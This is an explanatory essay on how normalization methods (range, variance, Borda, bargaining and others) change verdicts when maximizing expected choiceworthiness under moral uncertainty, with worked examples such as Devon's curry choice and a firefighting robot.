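# How normalization choices change verdicts in applied and AI decisions under moral uncertainty

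## What is normalization, and why does a morally uncertain decision need it?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. Someone can know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know whether she is morally required to make it. Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act under such uncertainty, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the question returned to philosophy toward the end of the twentieth. The default answer now is to weigh each theory by how likely it is to be true and by how much is at stake if it is. But each theory measures those stakes in its own unit, so weighing them requires a rule for comparing the units, called a normalization.

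The problem can arise even when ordering dinner. In the online essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry, and he would enjoy the fish about twice as much. He is unsure between two versions of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. One version counts a fish's pleasure or pain a tenth as much as a human's, and the other counts only human pleasure and pain. He gives the first a 25% chance of being right and the second a 75% chance.

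Those percentages are Devon's credences, the probabilities he gives to the moral theories, and they sum to one. An option's choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours it. On the fish-counting theory, the fish curry has a choiceworthiness of −90, which is Devon's 10 units of enjoyment minus 100 units of suffering.

| Option | Fish count (25%) | Only humans count (75%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
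|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 | −15 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column comes from the default method, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An agent who follows it multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The sum is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15 for the fish curry and 5 for the tofu. Devon should order the tofu, although he is 75% confident that the fish is the better choice.

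The main argument for MEC is that people already treat factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a woman who is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

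### Why the unit matters

Only some of the information in Devon's table belongs to the theories. If going without dinner scores 0, then on the fish-counting theory the gap between tofu and fish (95) is nineteen times the gap between tofu and nothing (5). That ratio is a moral claim, but neither 95 nor 5 is one on its own, just as it isn't a physical fact that water boils at 100 rather than 212. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ by a multiplier and an added constant, and a theory's scores can be changed in the same way. If a function CW represents a theory, then k × CW + c represents it equally well for any positive number k and any number c.

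Adding a constant c to one theory's choiceworthiness values raises the expected choiceworthiness of every option by the same amount, the credence in that theory times c, so the order of the options stays the same. The multiplier can change the order because it stretches the differences between options on one theory but not on its rival.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the danger with one theory whose values are in "utils" and another whose values are in "micro-utils", or millionths of a util. Converting Devon's human-only theory to micro-utils raises its scores to 10,000,000 for the fish and 5,000,000 for the tofu without changing the theory. If Devon uses these scores in the formula with the old ones for the fish-counting theory, the fish curry totals 7,499,977.5 and the tofu 3,750,001.25, so he should now order the fish, even though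 his beliefs about fish, curry and morality haven't changed.

The choiceworthiness numbers that different theories assign need a common scale before they can be added. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, define a normalization method as a way of choosing the functions that represent the theories together, so that they lie on such a scale. For example, range normalization gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options, and variance normalization gives every theory the same variance of choiceworthiness across options.

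Any such method sets an exchange rate, the number of units of one theory's value that count as one unit of another's. In Devon's case, let one unit on the fish-counting theory count as r units on the human-only theory. Tofu wins when 0.25 × 95 × r exceeds 0.75 × 5, or when r is above about 0.158. The table assumes a rate of 1. The mix-up with micro-utils amounts to a rate of one millionth.

### Is there a true exchange rate?

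Both of Devon's theories are about pleasure and pain, and the essay stipulates that they value human pleasure equally, so the obvious normalization is to count a unit of human pleasure the same on both. Philosophers call this the common ground approach, and it works where theories overlap. It is little help to someone who is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that forbids killing an innocent person even to save five others. To apply MEC, she must know whether four extra deaths matter more on the utilitarian theory than one killing does on the other, and neither theory contains the answer.

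Intuition can sometimes narrow the range. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income to fight extreme poverty. MacAskill and colleagues compare the stakes if he is right with the stakes if he is wrong and people have good reason to spend the money on themselves. They estimate that saving a child's life by donation costs about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to let a child drown in order to keep $3,200, and probably still wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. At one in a hundred, the intuition is less clear. The stakes on Singer's view are therefore at least ten times those on the opposing view, and perhaps less than a hundred times. On these rough figures, a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to make giving right, and a credence below 1% is too little. Between 1% and 10%, the verdict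 depends on the exact ratio of the stakes.

Sceptics think there is no true exchange rate between moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord cite several philosophers who hold that comparisons between theories are never possible, and John Broome, who thinks they almost never are. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, explains the worry by analogy with national currencies, which have exchange rates without a master currency. The lack of a master scale of moral value would therefore not matter much by itself. The worry is that any rate would be arbitrary, since moral theories typically include nothing about how their values compare with those of other theories.

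MacAskill and colleagues reject this. In their view, choiceworthiness is a single quantity that every theory ascribes to options in some amount, so a utilitarianism with all its values doubled is a different theory from the original. On this view, the multiplier is something to have credences about rather than a free choice of unit. One can ask what evidence could favor one utilitarianism over the other, since both rank every possible act the same way. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to the usual method of ethics, which combines intuitions about cases with theoretical argument, but that may still leave a wide range of multipliers plausible.

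The sceptic still has to choose a dinner, and going hungry is also a choice. MEC recommends tofu at rates above 0.158 and fish at rates below it, so whichever curry Devon buys is the one MEC would recommend at some rate, even if he believes in none. He could deny that his moral doubts affect what he ought to do. Some philosophers take this view, holding that what he ought to do depends on the true moral theory and his beliefs about the facts. But he doesn't know which theory is true, so if he wants guidance, he needs one of the several methods that work without a rate.

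The simplest approach, My Favourite Theory, is to do what the theory with the highest credence recommends. Devon would buy the fish. He would still buy it if his credence in the human-only theory fell to 51% and the stakes on the other theory were a thousand times as large.

The Borda rule, adapted from elections, uses only rankings, so it suits moral theories that rank options without any measure of how far apart they are. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the agent adds up these scores, weighted by her credence in each theory. In an example that *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* takes from MacAskill's doctoral thesis, a judge is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal;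 34% in one that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. The retrial wins with a score of 0.68, against −0.08 for acquittal and −0.6 for conviction, whereas under My Favourite Theory she would convict because she has the most credence in the first theory.

A third approach models the theories as parties to a negotiation. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) take an option's gain over a fallback position according to each theory and raise it to the power of the credence in that theory. They then multiply the results and choose the option with the largest product. Rescaling a theory multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the units don't affect which option is chosen, but the method requires choosing a fallback.

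Avoiding the exchange rate has drawbacks. My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite, and the rule can require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong. Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, has given it up for another reason. Suppose two theories start at 50% each, and a forthcoming argument will tip the balance slightly toward one of them. The agent will then choose between an option worth 5 on the stronger theory and 1 on the weaker, and a compromise worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory picks the first option whichever theory gains. Before the argument arrives, that plan has an expected value only a little above 3 on either theory, while the compromise guarantees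 4. The argument doesn't compare value between theories, so a sceptic about such comparisons cannot reject it on that ground. Gustafsson extends it to the Borda rule and to variance normalization.

### Stakes sensitivity and fanaticism

MEC appeals to people because it gives a theory more influence when more is at stake according to that theory. It seems reckless to do something with a 51% chance of being slightly right and a 49% chance of being an atrocity, and MEC explains why. A consistent sceptic can reply, as Gustafsson does, that this complaint presupposes a comparison between "slightly right" on one theory and "atrocity" on another. That is true, but few people find the choice any less reckless as a result.

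MEC's sensitivity to stakes can lead to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence controls a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Hardly anyone believes this theory, yet under MEC it could govern most of what a person does.

Suppose that a man can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which the lie itself is only as bad as losing a hundredth of a life. He also has a one-in-a-million credence in a near-absolutist theory that permits lying only for a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. If a life saved counts the same on both theories, the lie scores about +10 on utilitarianism and about −10^100 on the near-absolutist theory. Weighted by his credence, the near-absolutist loss is still about 10^94, so MEC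 forbids the lie and ten people die. The verdict would be the same if his credence in the near-absolutist theory were a billion times smaller.

Much smaller numbers can have this effect. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. The room on the right holds one collapsed person, and the room on the left has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism scores left at −1 and right at −2, while a duty-based theory that puts the visible victim first scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, the totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right because of a theory with 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues maintain that the gap in magnitude is part of the theories' content and that normalization cannot simply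 remove it. But their model assumes a shared scale from the outset. If one unit on the duty-based theory counted as less than 0.011 of a utilitarian unit, the robot would go left.

The verdict in the lying case also depends on the exchange rate. Suppose we set the rate so that a lie is equally bad on both theories, instead of so that saving a life is equally good on both. The lie then scores −0.01 on both, and saving ten lives is worth almost nothing on the near-absolutist theory, about 10^−101. MEC now recommends the lie by a wide margin, although the theories and credences haven't changed.

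MacAskill and colleagues discuss a version of this case in which lying is infinitely wrong. They find it somewhat more natural to assume that both theories give a life the same value, but they are not certain, and they suggest that the agent divide his credence between the two comparisons. They keep absolutism fixed and split utilitarianism into two versions. MEC then recommends the lie.

The verdict depends heavily on which theory supplies the fixed unit and which is split into versions. In the finite case, if the near-absolutist theory supplies the unit, a credence of about one in a billion in the version of utilitarianism that matches it on lying is enough to permit the lie. If utilitarianism supplies the unit and the near-absolutist theory is split into two versions, almost any credence in the version that matches utilitarianism on lives is enough to forbid the lie.

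## How can the same theories and credences give opposite verdicts?

Devon's dinner depended on whether one unit on the fish-counting theory counted as more or less than 0.158 of a unit on the human-only theory. Any dispute between two theories over two options has a tipping point like this. Suppose theory 1 prefers A to B by d₁ of its own units, theory 2 prefers B to A by d₂ of its own, and the agent has credence p in theory 1 and 1 − p in theory 2. A normalization multiplies the theories' numbers by scale factors, k₁ and k₂. MEC then favours A over B when

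p × k₁ × d₁ > (1 − p) × k₂ × d₂

Each side is a credence times a scale factor times a difference. The credences come from the agent and the differences come from the theories, but the scale factors have to come from a normalization. Only their ratio, the exchange rate r = k₁ / k₂, affects the verdict, and A wins when r is above (1 − p)d₂ / (p × d₁). Two normalizations give opposite verdicts on A and B when this threshold lies between their exchange rates.

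In this condition, multiplying the rate by ten has the same effect as multiplying the odds on theory 1 by ten, which would raise a 50% credence to 91%. Few arguments in ethics change anyone's credence that much, and normalizations can differ by much more than a factor of ten.

### Verdicts that hold at every rate

When two theories disagree, MEC can follow the one with less credence, however small that credence is, if the exchange rate between their units favors it enough. If an agent has 99% credence in a theory that prefers A and 1% in one that prefers B by the same number of units, MEC picks B once a unit on the minority theory counts as more than 99 units on the other. With only 0.01% credence in the minority theory, the threshold is 9,999.

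The same reasoning covers any number of theories. If a theory with some credence ranks another option above A, one can raise that theory's scale factor, holding the others fixed, until its preference for that option outweighs the other theories' combined preference for A. If every theory ranks A best or tied for best, every term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term for any rival. So whatever the credences, A comes out top or tied for top at every exchange rate if and only if every theory with some credence ranks it best or tied for best. This is a reason for caution about applied ethics, where some philosophers have hoped that moral uncertainty would yield robust lessons despite moral disagreement. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) argues that they have drawn those lessons too simplistically.

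Changing the rate cannot make MEC choose an option when every theory ranks another available option higher. The higher-ranked option has a larger term for every theory, so its total is larger whatever the rate. MEC therefore meets the Pareto condition, which rules out such choices.

This guarantee assumes that the credences are the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, drop that assumption. They describe a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in the right room or scarce insulin in the left room. It can accurately predict the outcome of saving the patient, but its forecast for the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the left room and leave it unchanged for the right.

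With credences like these, MEC can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that both theories preferred the left room, utilitarianism by 10 to 9 and a duty-based theory by 2 to 1. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for the left room and 0.9 for the right, the left room totals 2.8 and the right room 8.2. Szabo and Modgil liken the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled, and they don't think it is necessarily a defect. Once credences vary between options, however, adding a constant to a theory's scores no longer adds the same amount to every total. Subtracting 9 from both utilitarian scores changes nothing in the theory, but the left room then wins by 1.9 to 0.1. A designer who adopts such credences must therefore justify a zero point for each theory as well as an exchange rate.

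An agent may also have grounds to exclude some rates without knowing the right one. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, worked on the parallel problem of comparing different people's welfare. Economists had mostly assumed that such comparisons were either fully possible or not possible at all, and he developed a continuum of assumptions in between. For moral theories, an intermediate assumption would be a range of admissible rates, and a verdict that holds throughout the range is safe even if it is contested. An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how wide that range can be:

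| Option | Theory 1 (50%) | Theory 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

If units on the two theories count equally, C beats B by 50 to 49.5. But B wins whenever a unit on theory 2 counts as more than 1/90 and less than 9/10 of a unit on theory 1. Although neither theory ranks B first, both place it close to the top, and anyone who knew that the exchange rate fell within that range could choose B without knowing the exact rate.

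### Six statistical methods

When nothing in the theories fixes a rate, one can look at the spread of each theory's numbers and stretch or shrink them until the spreads match. The methods differ in how they measure spread. Range normalization uses the gap between the best and worst options:

CW′(A) = (CW(A) − min) / (max − min)

Variance normalization uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. With n options and a mean score of μ,

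CW′(A) = (CW(A) − μ) / σ, where σ² = (1/n) × Σ (CW(X) − μ)²

and the sum runs over every option X. Statisticians know the result as a z-score.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare these two methods with four others. Mean-absolute-difference normalization equalizes the average gap between two options, and median-deviation normalization equalizes the average distance from the median option. Max-mean normalization equalizes the gap between the best option and the average, and mean-min normalization equalizes the gap between the average and the worst option. All six methods leave a theory unchanged if it scores every option the same, because such a theory doesn't affect the choice.

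Normalization methods can disagree even in a small example. Theory 1 has credence 0.52 and scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0. Theory 2 has credence 0.48 and scores B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. C cannot win, because it ties with B on theory 1 and loses to B on theory 2. That leaves A and B, which differ by one unit on each theory. If each theory's scores are divided by their spread, A wins when the odds on theory 1, p / (1 − p), exceed theory 1's spread divided by theory 2's, where p is the credence in theory 1.

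| Method | Spread of theory 1 | Spread of theory 2 | Credence in theory 1 that A needs | Choice at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.50 | A |
| Median deviation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean-min | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.40 | A |
| Variance (standard deviation) | 0.471 | 0.408 | 0.536 | B |
| Max-mean | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 | B |
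| Borda rule | ranks only | ranks only | 0.571 | B |

Theory 1's scores have a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, and theory 2's have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/6. After variance normalization, A scores 1.414 and B and C each score −0.707 on theory 1, while A scores −1.225, B scores 1.225 and C scores 0 on theory 2. Weighting by credence gives 0.148 for A, 0.220 for B and −0.368 for C.

C causes the disagreement even though it can't win. Theory 2 scores C halfway between the other options, which lowers the standard deviation of its scores but leaves their range at 1. Variance normalization therefore scales theory 2 up enough to put B ahead. If theory 2 scored C below about 0.18, variance normalization would choose A as well. Range, mean absolute difference and median deviation agree because, with three equally weighted options, the last two are each a fixed fraction of the range. Under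 equal weighting, these methods can differ only when there are at least four options.

Max-mean and mean-min have opposite effects on theory 1's influence because one of its options scores far above the rest. Its average score is therefore close to its worst and far from its best, so mean-min scales its scores up relative to theory 2's, while max-mean scales them down. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both methods because of how they treat mirror-image theories, where one has a few outstandingly good options and the other has a few outstandingly bad ones. There seems to be no reason to give either theory more influence, yet each method does. Critics of range normalization had proposed these methods mainly to show that using the range was an arbitrary choice.

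The Borda rule also chooses B, but it uses only each theory's ranking of the options. On theory 1, A is ahead of B by 3 points, because B ties for last. On theory 2, B is ahead of A by 4 points, because C comes between them. The result would be the same whether theory 2 scored C at 0.999 or 0.001. MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule ignores how far apart the options are even when a theory specifies this. In their earlier table, B is second on both theories, and the Borda rule gives all three options the same score. All six statistical methods choose B there, because theory 2's scores are theory 1's in reverse order and multiplied by ten, so every method sets the same rate.

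### How far apart can range and variance be?

In the three-option example, range and variance normalization disagree only when the credence in theory 1 is between 0.50 and about 0.536. Hardly anyone knows their moral credences that precisely, so the disagreement seems unimportant here. The interval can be far wider when the theories distribute value in very different ways.

Range and variance normalization can give different verdicts because the ratio of range to standard deviation differs between theories. This ratio is 2.12 for theory 1 and 2.45 for theory 2, which is 1.15 times as large. Choosing A therefore requires even odds on theory 1 under range normalization, but odds of 1.15 to 1 under variance normalization. The ratio is never below 2, its value when half of a theory's options are at the top of its range and half are at the bottom. It has no upper limit, and can be in the millions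 for a theory that scores nearly all options alike but puts a few very far away.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe a case with a theory of each kind. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into forbidden and permitted, and treats the acts within each group as nearly equal. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Utilitarianism requires the lie, which absolutism forbids.

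Suppose she normalizes by range, measured across all the decisions she might face rather than just this one. A lie then takes up the absolutist theory's whole range, so it counts as much as the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes on the utilitarian theory. If her family has four members and each life counts as one unit, saving them covers 4 of the 20 billion units in the utilitarian range. Under MEC, she should not lie, and this holds for any credence in absolutism above about one in five billion. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

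Variance normalization's verdict depends on how common the extremes are. Suppose that absolutism forbids half of all options and that the standard deviation of utilitarian value is 100 lives. The lie then loses 2 standard deviations on absolutism and gains 0.04 on utilitarianism. Weighted by credence, the loss is 0.02 and the gain is 0.0396, so Sophie should lie. The verdict would change only if her credence in absolutism rose to about 2%. For credences in absolutism between one in five billion and about 2%, range and variance normalization give opposite verdicts.

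But if one option in a million reached either end of the utilitarian scale, the standard deviation would be about 10 million lives. Saving four people would then be worth less than a millionth of a standard deviation, and variance normalization would forbid the lie too. It would also forbid the lie if the standard deviation were still 100 lives but absolutism forbade only one option in a hundred, because absolutism's gap between forbidden and permitted options would grow to about ten standard deviations. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord are right that variance gives absolutism less power than range does here, but absolutism may still have enough power to stop Sophie from lying to save her family.

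### Why two options make a majority vote

If Sophie measured spread within the present decision only, lying would win under all six methods. When two options count equally, a theory that ranks one above the other by g has a range of g and a mean absolute difference of g. Its standard deviation, median deviation, max-mean gap and mean-min gap are all g/2. Dividing by any of these removes g, so every theory puts its top option ahead by the same amount, and the option backed by more total credence wins. The Borda rule gives the same answer because every theory puts its top option 2 points ahead.

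Devon's choice between the curries is of this kind. The theories' gaps of 95 and 5 units no longer matter, so he should order the fish because 75% of his credence favors it and 25% opposes it. The firefighting robot that had to choose between one visible victim and a room that might hold four people would follow its 99% credence in utilitarianism and go left, so the duty-based theory would no longer control the decision. The step that prevents fanaticism in the robot's case also makes Devon's choice completely insensitive to the stakes.

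When the credences are equal, these methods give no answer. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can save five people by killing one, and she divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing. Equalizing the spread within the decision produces a tie, and the slightest change in credence would break it.

With two options, all these methods amount to choosing whichever option is more likely to be right. Under this rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Option, a 51% chance that an act is slightly right outweighs a 49% chance that it is an atrocity.

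One way to keep some stakes sensitivity is to equalize something other than spread. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same total amount of choiceworthiness, s, to distribute over the options:

CW′(A) = s × CW(A) / Σ CW(X)

All scores must be zero or above. Leicht compares a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a world of a hundred people with 101 units each. If each theory's scores add up to s = 100, a theory that counts average well-being gives the small world 50.25 and the large one 49.75, while a theory that counts total well-being gives the large world nearly all 100 points. A credence of about 0.5% in the total view is therefore enough to favor the large world, whereas equalizing the spread of each theory's scores would require more than 50%.

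The result depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. Measuring average well-being from a baseline of 100 would give the two worlds scores of 1 and 0, so the average view would put all its points on the small world and the decision would again go to the majority. A neutral level of well-being gives grounds for objecting to a change of baseline, but a theory that specifies only how far apart options are has no such level, and Leicht allows any transformation of its scores that keeps them from going negative. In the three-option example, setting each theory's worst score to zero makes his method equivalent to mean-min, and it chooses A.

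## Does it matter which options are counted when a theory's scale is measured?

Range normalization forbade Sophie from lying to the murderer when she measured each theory's range across every decision she might face, but permitted the lie when she measured range within the present decision only. Her theories, credences and method were the same both times.

Narrow normalization counts only the options in the present decision. The agent calculates the spread of each theory's scores over those options, divides the scores by that spread and applies MEC. She repeats this at each decision, so every theory's normalized scores always have the same spread, unless the theory scores all the options alike.

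Broad normalization fixes one scale for all decisions. The agent considers every decision D she might face, gives each a probability P(D), and works out theory i's expected spread:

Sᵢ = Σ P(D) × (spread of theory i in D)

She then divides the theory's scores by Sᵢ in every decision. For variance normalization, she instead averages the variances and divides by the square root of that average. Bargaining methods require a similar choice between "small worlds" and "grand worlds".

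Suppose an agent has 70% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in a Kantian theory. Half of her decisions are about whether to tell a lie, and half are about whether to break a promise in order to make a large donation. Utilitarianism favours lying and breaking the promise, and the Kantian theory opposes both.

| Decision | Utilitarian gap | Kantian gap | Gaps after narrow scaling | Gaps after broad scaling |
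|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 2 | 8 | 1 and 1 | 0.04 and 1.6 |
| Donation | 98 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.96 and 0.4 |

Narrow normalization follows utilitarianism in both decisions because utilitarianism has more credence. Under broad normalization, the expected gaps are 50 and 5. The case against lying is then 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 and the case for it is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, so she tells the truth. She makes the donation, since the case for it is 1.37 and the case against it is 0.12. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give this sensitivity to stakes as their more important reason for preferring broad methods.

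### A cycle of recommendations

Their other reason is that narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. Here is the case from their appendix, with two of the options relabelled:

| Option | Theory R (40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the agent can choose only between A and B. Theories R and S favour A, and theory T favours B. Narrow normalization gives every theory the same gap between the two options, so A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, theories R and T favour B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, theories S and T favour C, so C wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Every narrow statistical method produces this cycle, because all of them reduce a choice between two options to a majority vote.

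The cycle arises because narrow normalization ignores how large the gaps between options are. On theory R, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. If the agent is equally likely to face each of the three choices, every theory has an expected range of 4/3, so broad range normalization keeps the relative scale shown in the table. A then beats C by 0.8 to 0.6. The totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, and because each option's total is the same in every choice, the rankings cannot form a cycle.

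An agent with cyclical preferences might pay a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, ending up with C again and less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such "money pumps" show anything wrong with narrow methods. They cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with cyclical preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward induction (reasoning from the last choice back to the first) is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

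### Sepielli's objections

Ted Lockhart proposed narrow range normalization in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. He compared it to a democratic election, in which votes count equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli objected in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), he added that it makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available, assigns moral value inconsistently, can lead to dominated courses of action, and is arbitrary.

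The inconsistency objection is that the same two acts can be equally far apart on both theories in one decision and unequally far apart in another. MacAskill and colleagues answer both this objection and the one about stakes by using normalization only for theories whose values cannot be compared, as a way of reaching a decision. If there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, narrow normalization cannot misrepresent it, and two scales cannot contradict each other when neither is meant to show how the theories compare.

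This reply doesn't help with dominated courses of action. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories and considers three proposals, one after another. Each proposal is worth +1 on two of the theories and −5 on the third, which is a different theory each time. Under narrow normalization, she accepts every proposal, since two-thirds of her credence is in favour. But accepting all three scores −3 on every theory, while rejecting all three scores 0, so accepting them is worse regardless of how the theories compare with one another. Broad normalization across the three decisions puts the theories on the same scale, so each proposal has an expected value of −1 and she rejects it.

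MacAskill and colleagues say that whether an agent should foresee her later choices and pick the best sequence is a separate question. If she treats the three proposals as one decision with eight possible plans, she must reject all three proposals under narrow normalization. Gustafsson objects to measuring scales over whole plans because the right choice now would then depend on options that are no longer open. An agent who had already turned down two proposals would have to reject the third, even though she would have to accept it if it were the only one she had ever faced.

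### Options that nobody would choose

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option nobody would choose not change the choice among the others. Broad normalization meets this requirement if each theory's score for an option doesn't depend on what else is available, because a newly noticed option does not alter a scale the agent has already fixed. Narrow methods can violate it. In the earlier comparison of six methods, option C could not win, but B won under variance normalization when C was available. Without C, A would have won by 0.52 to 0.48.

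Range normalization has the same weakness. Suppose theory 1, with 60% credence, scores A at 10 and B at 0, while theory 2, with 40%, scores A at 0 and B at 10. A wins. Now add the option of burning down the building, which scores −90 on theory 1 and −1 on theory 2. Both theories rank arson last, but it widens theory 1's range to 100 and theory 2's to only 11. After normalization and weighting by credence, A's advantage on theory 1 is 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06, and B's advantage on theory 2 is 0.4 × 10/11 ≈ 0.36, so B wins. Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday trolley experiment tests a learning agent with such an option. Almost any real decision includsome terrible option that nobody would normally list, so a narrow verdict may depend on how thorough the list is.

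The Borda rule can violate the requirement too. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager must hire one of three applicants. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C; 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A; and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. C wins with a Borda score of 0.2, against 0 for A and −0.2 for B. If A withdraws, B wins, because the manager has 60% credence in theories that rank B above C.

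MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this result. Elections are held to the requirement partly because violating it encourages tactical voting, but that reason doesn't apply to moral theories, which cannot misreport their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues concede that someone who still finds the violation a compelling objection could reasonably prefer a broad method.

### Counting the same option twice

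Even adding a copy of an existing option can change the verdict. MacAskill and colleagues describe a bystander who can do nothing while a train kills five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, then pushing, then doing nothing. She splits the rest equally between two Kantian theories that both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks flicking the switch above pushing and the other ranks them equally. Under the Borda rule, flicking the switch wins with a score of 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing. Suppose she can flick the switch left or right with the same effect, and counts these as two options. Each still scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins.

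Variance normalization is also sensitive to copies. These scores, again from MacAskill and colleagues, have a variance of 54 on both theories:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

With 39% credence in theory 1, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12. If the agent instead counts D as two options with identical scores, the variance rises to 59.2 on theory 1 and to 66.24 on theory 2. Equalizing the variances again means multiplying theory 2's scores by about 0.945, the square root of 59.2/66.24. Counting D twice therefore changes the verdict, and A now beats D by 12.79 to 12.69.

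As a remedy, MacAskill and colleagues propose a measure, which gives each option a weight so that the weights sum to one. If D has a weight of 1/4 and the agent divides it into two versions, they share that quarter between them, so the mean, variance and verdict stay the same. The same remedy works for the Borda rule if the agent adds up the weights of the options above and below instead of counting them.

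Gustafsson points out that this works when an old option is described more finely, but not when a new option is added. Suppose an engineer installs a second switch that does exactly what the first does. The bystander's prior credence in using one switch or the other is higher than her prior credence in using the first alone, so the two switches together carry more weight than the first did. The second switch can therefore still change the verdict under a narrow method.

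### Which measure?

Broad normalization needs a measure over all the options an agent might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord attribute to Sepielli the suggestion to normalize over every conceivable option. They object that on many theories an option has no score until one knows what else is available.

Gustafsson adds that total utilitarianism has no best option, and so no finite range, because for any possible option there is another with more happiness. Its variance is also undefined unless extreme options have little enough weight, and a list of conceivable options doesn't include weights. If options with ten times the value have a thousandth of the weight, each tenfold increase in value adds a tenth as much to the variance as the one before, and the total is finite. If they have a tenth of the weight, each increase adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without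 limit.

A second possibility is to weight options by how likely the agent currently thinks she is to face them. Her moral scale would then change with her circumstances. Under variance normalization, Sophie was allowed to lie when absolutism forbade half of all options, but not when it forbade only one in a hundred. If she took a job in which forbidden options were that rare, she would therefore have to let her family die, even though she had learned nothing about ethics. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also worry that an agent could be required to choose an option knowing that she would afterwards wish she had chosen another.

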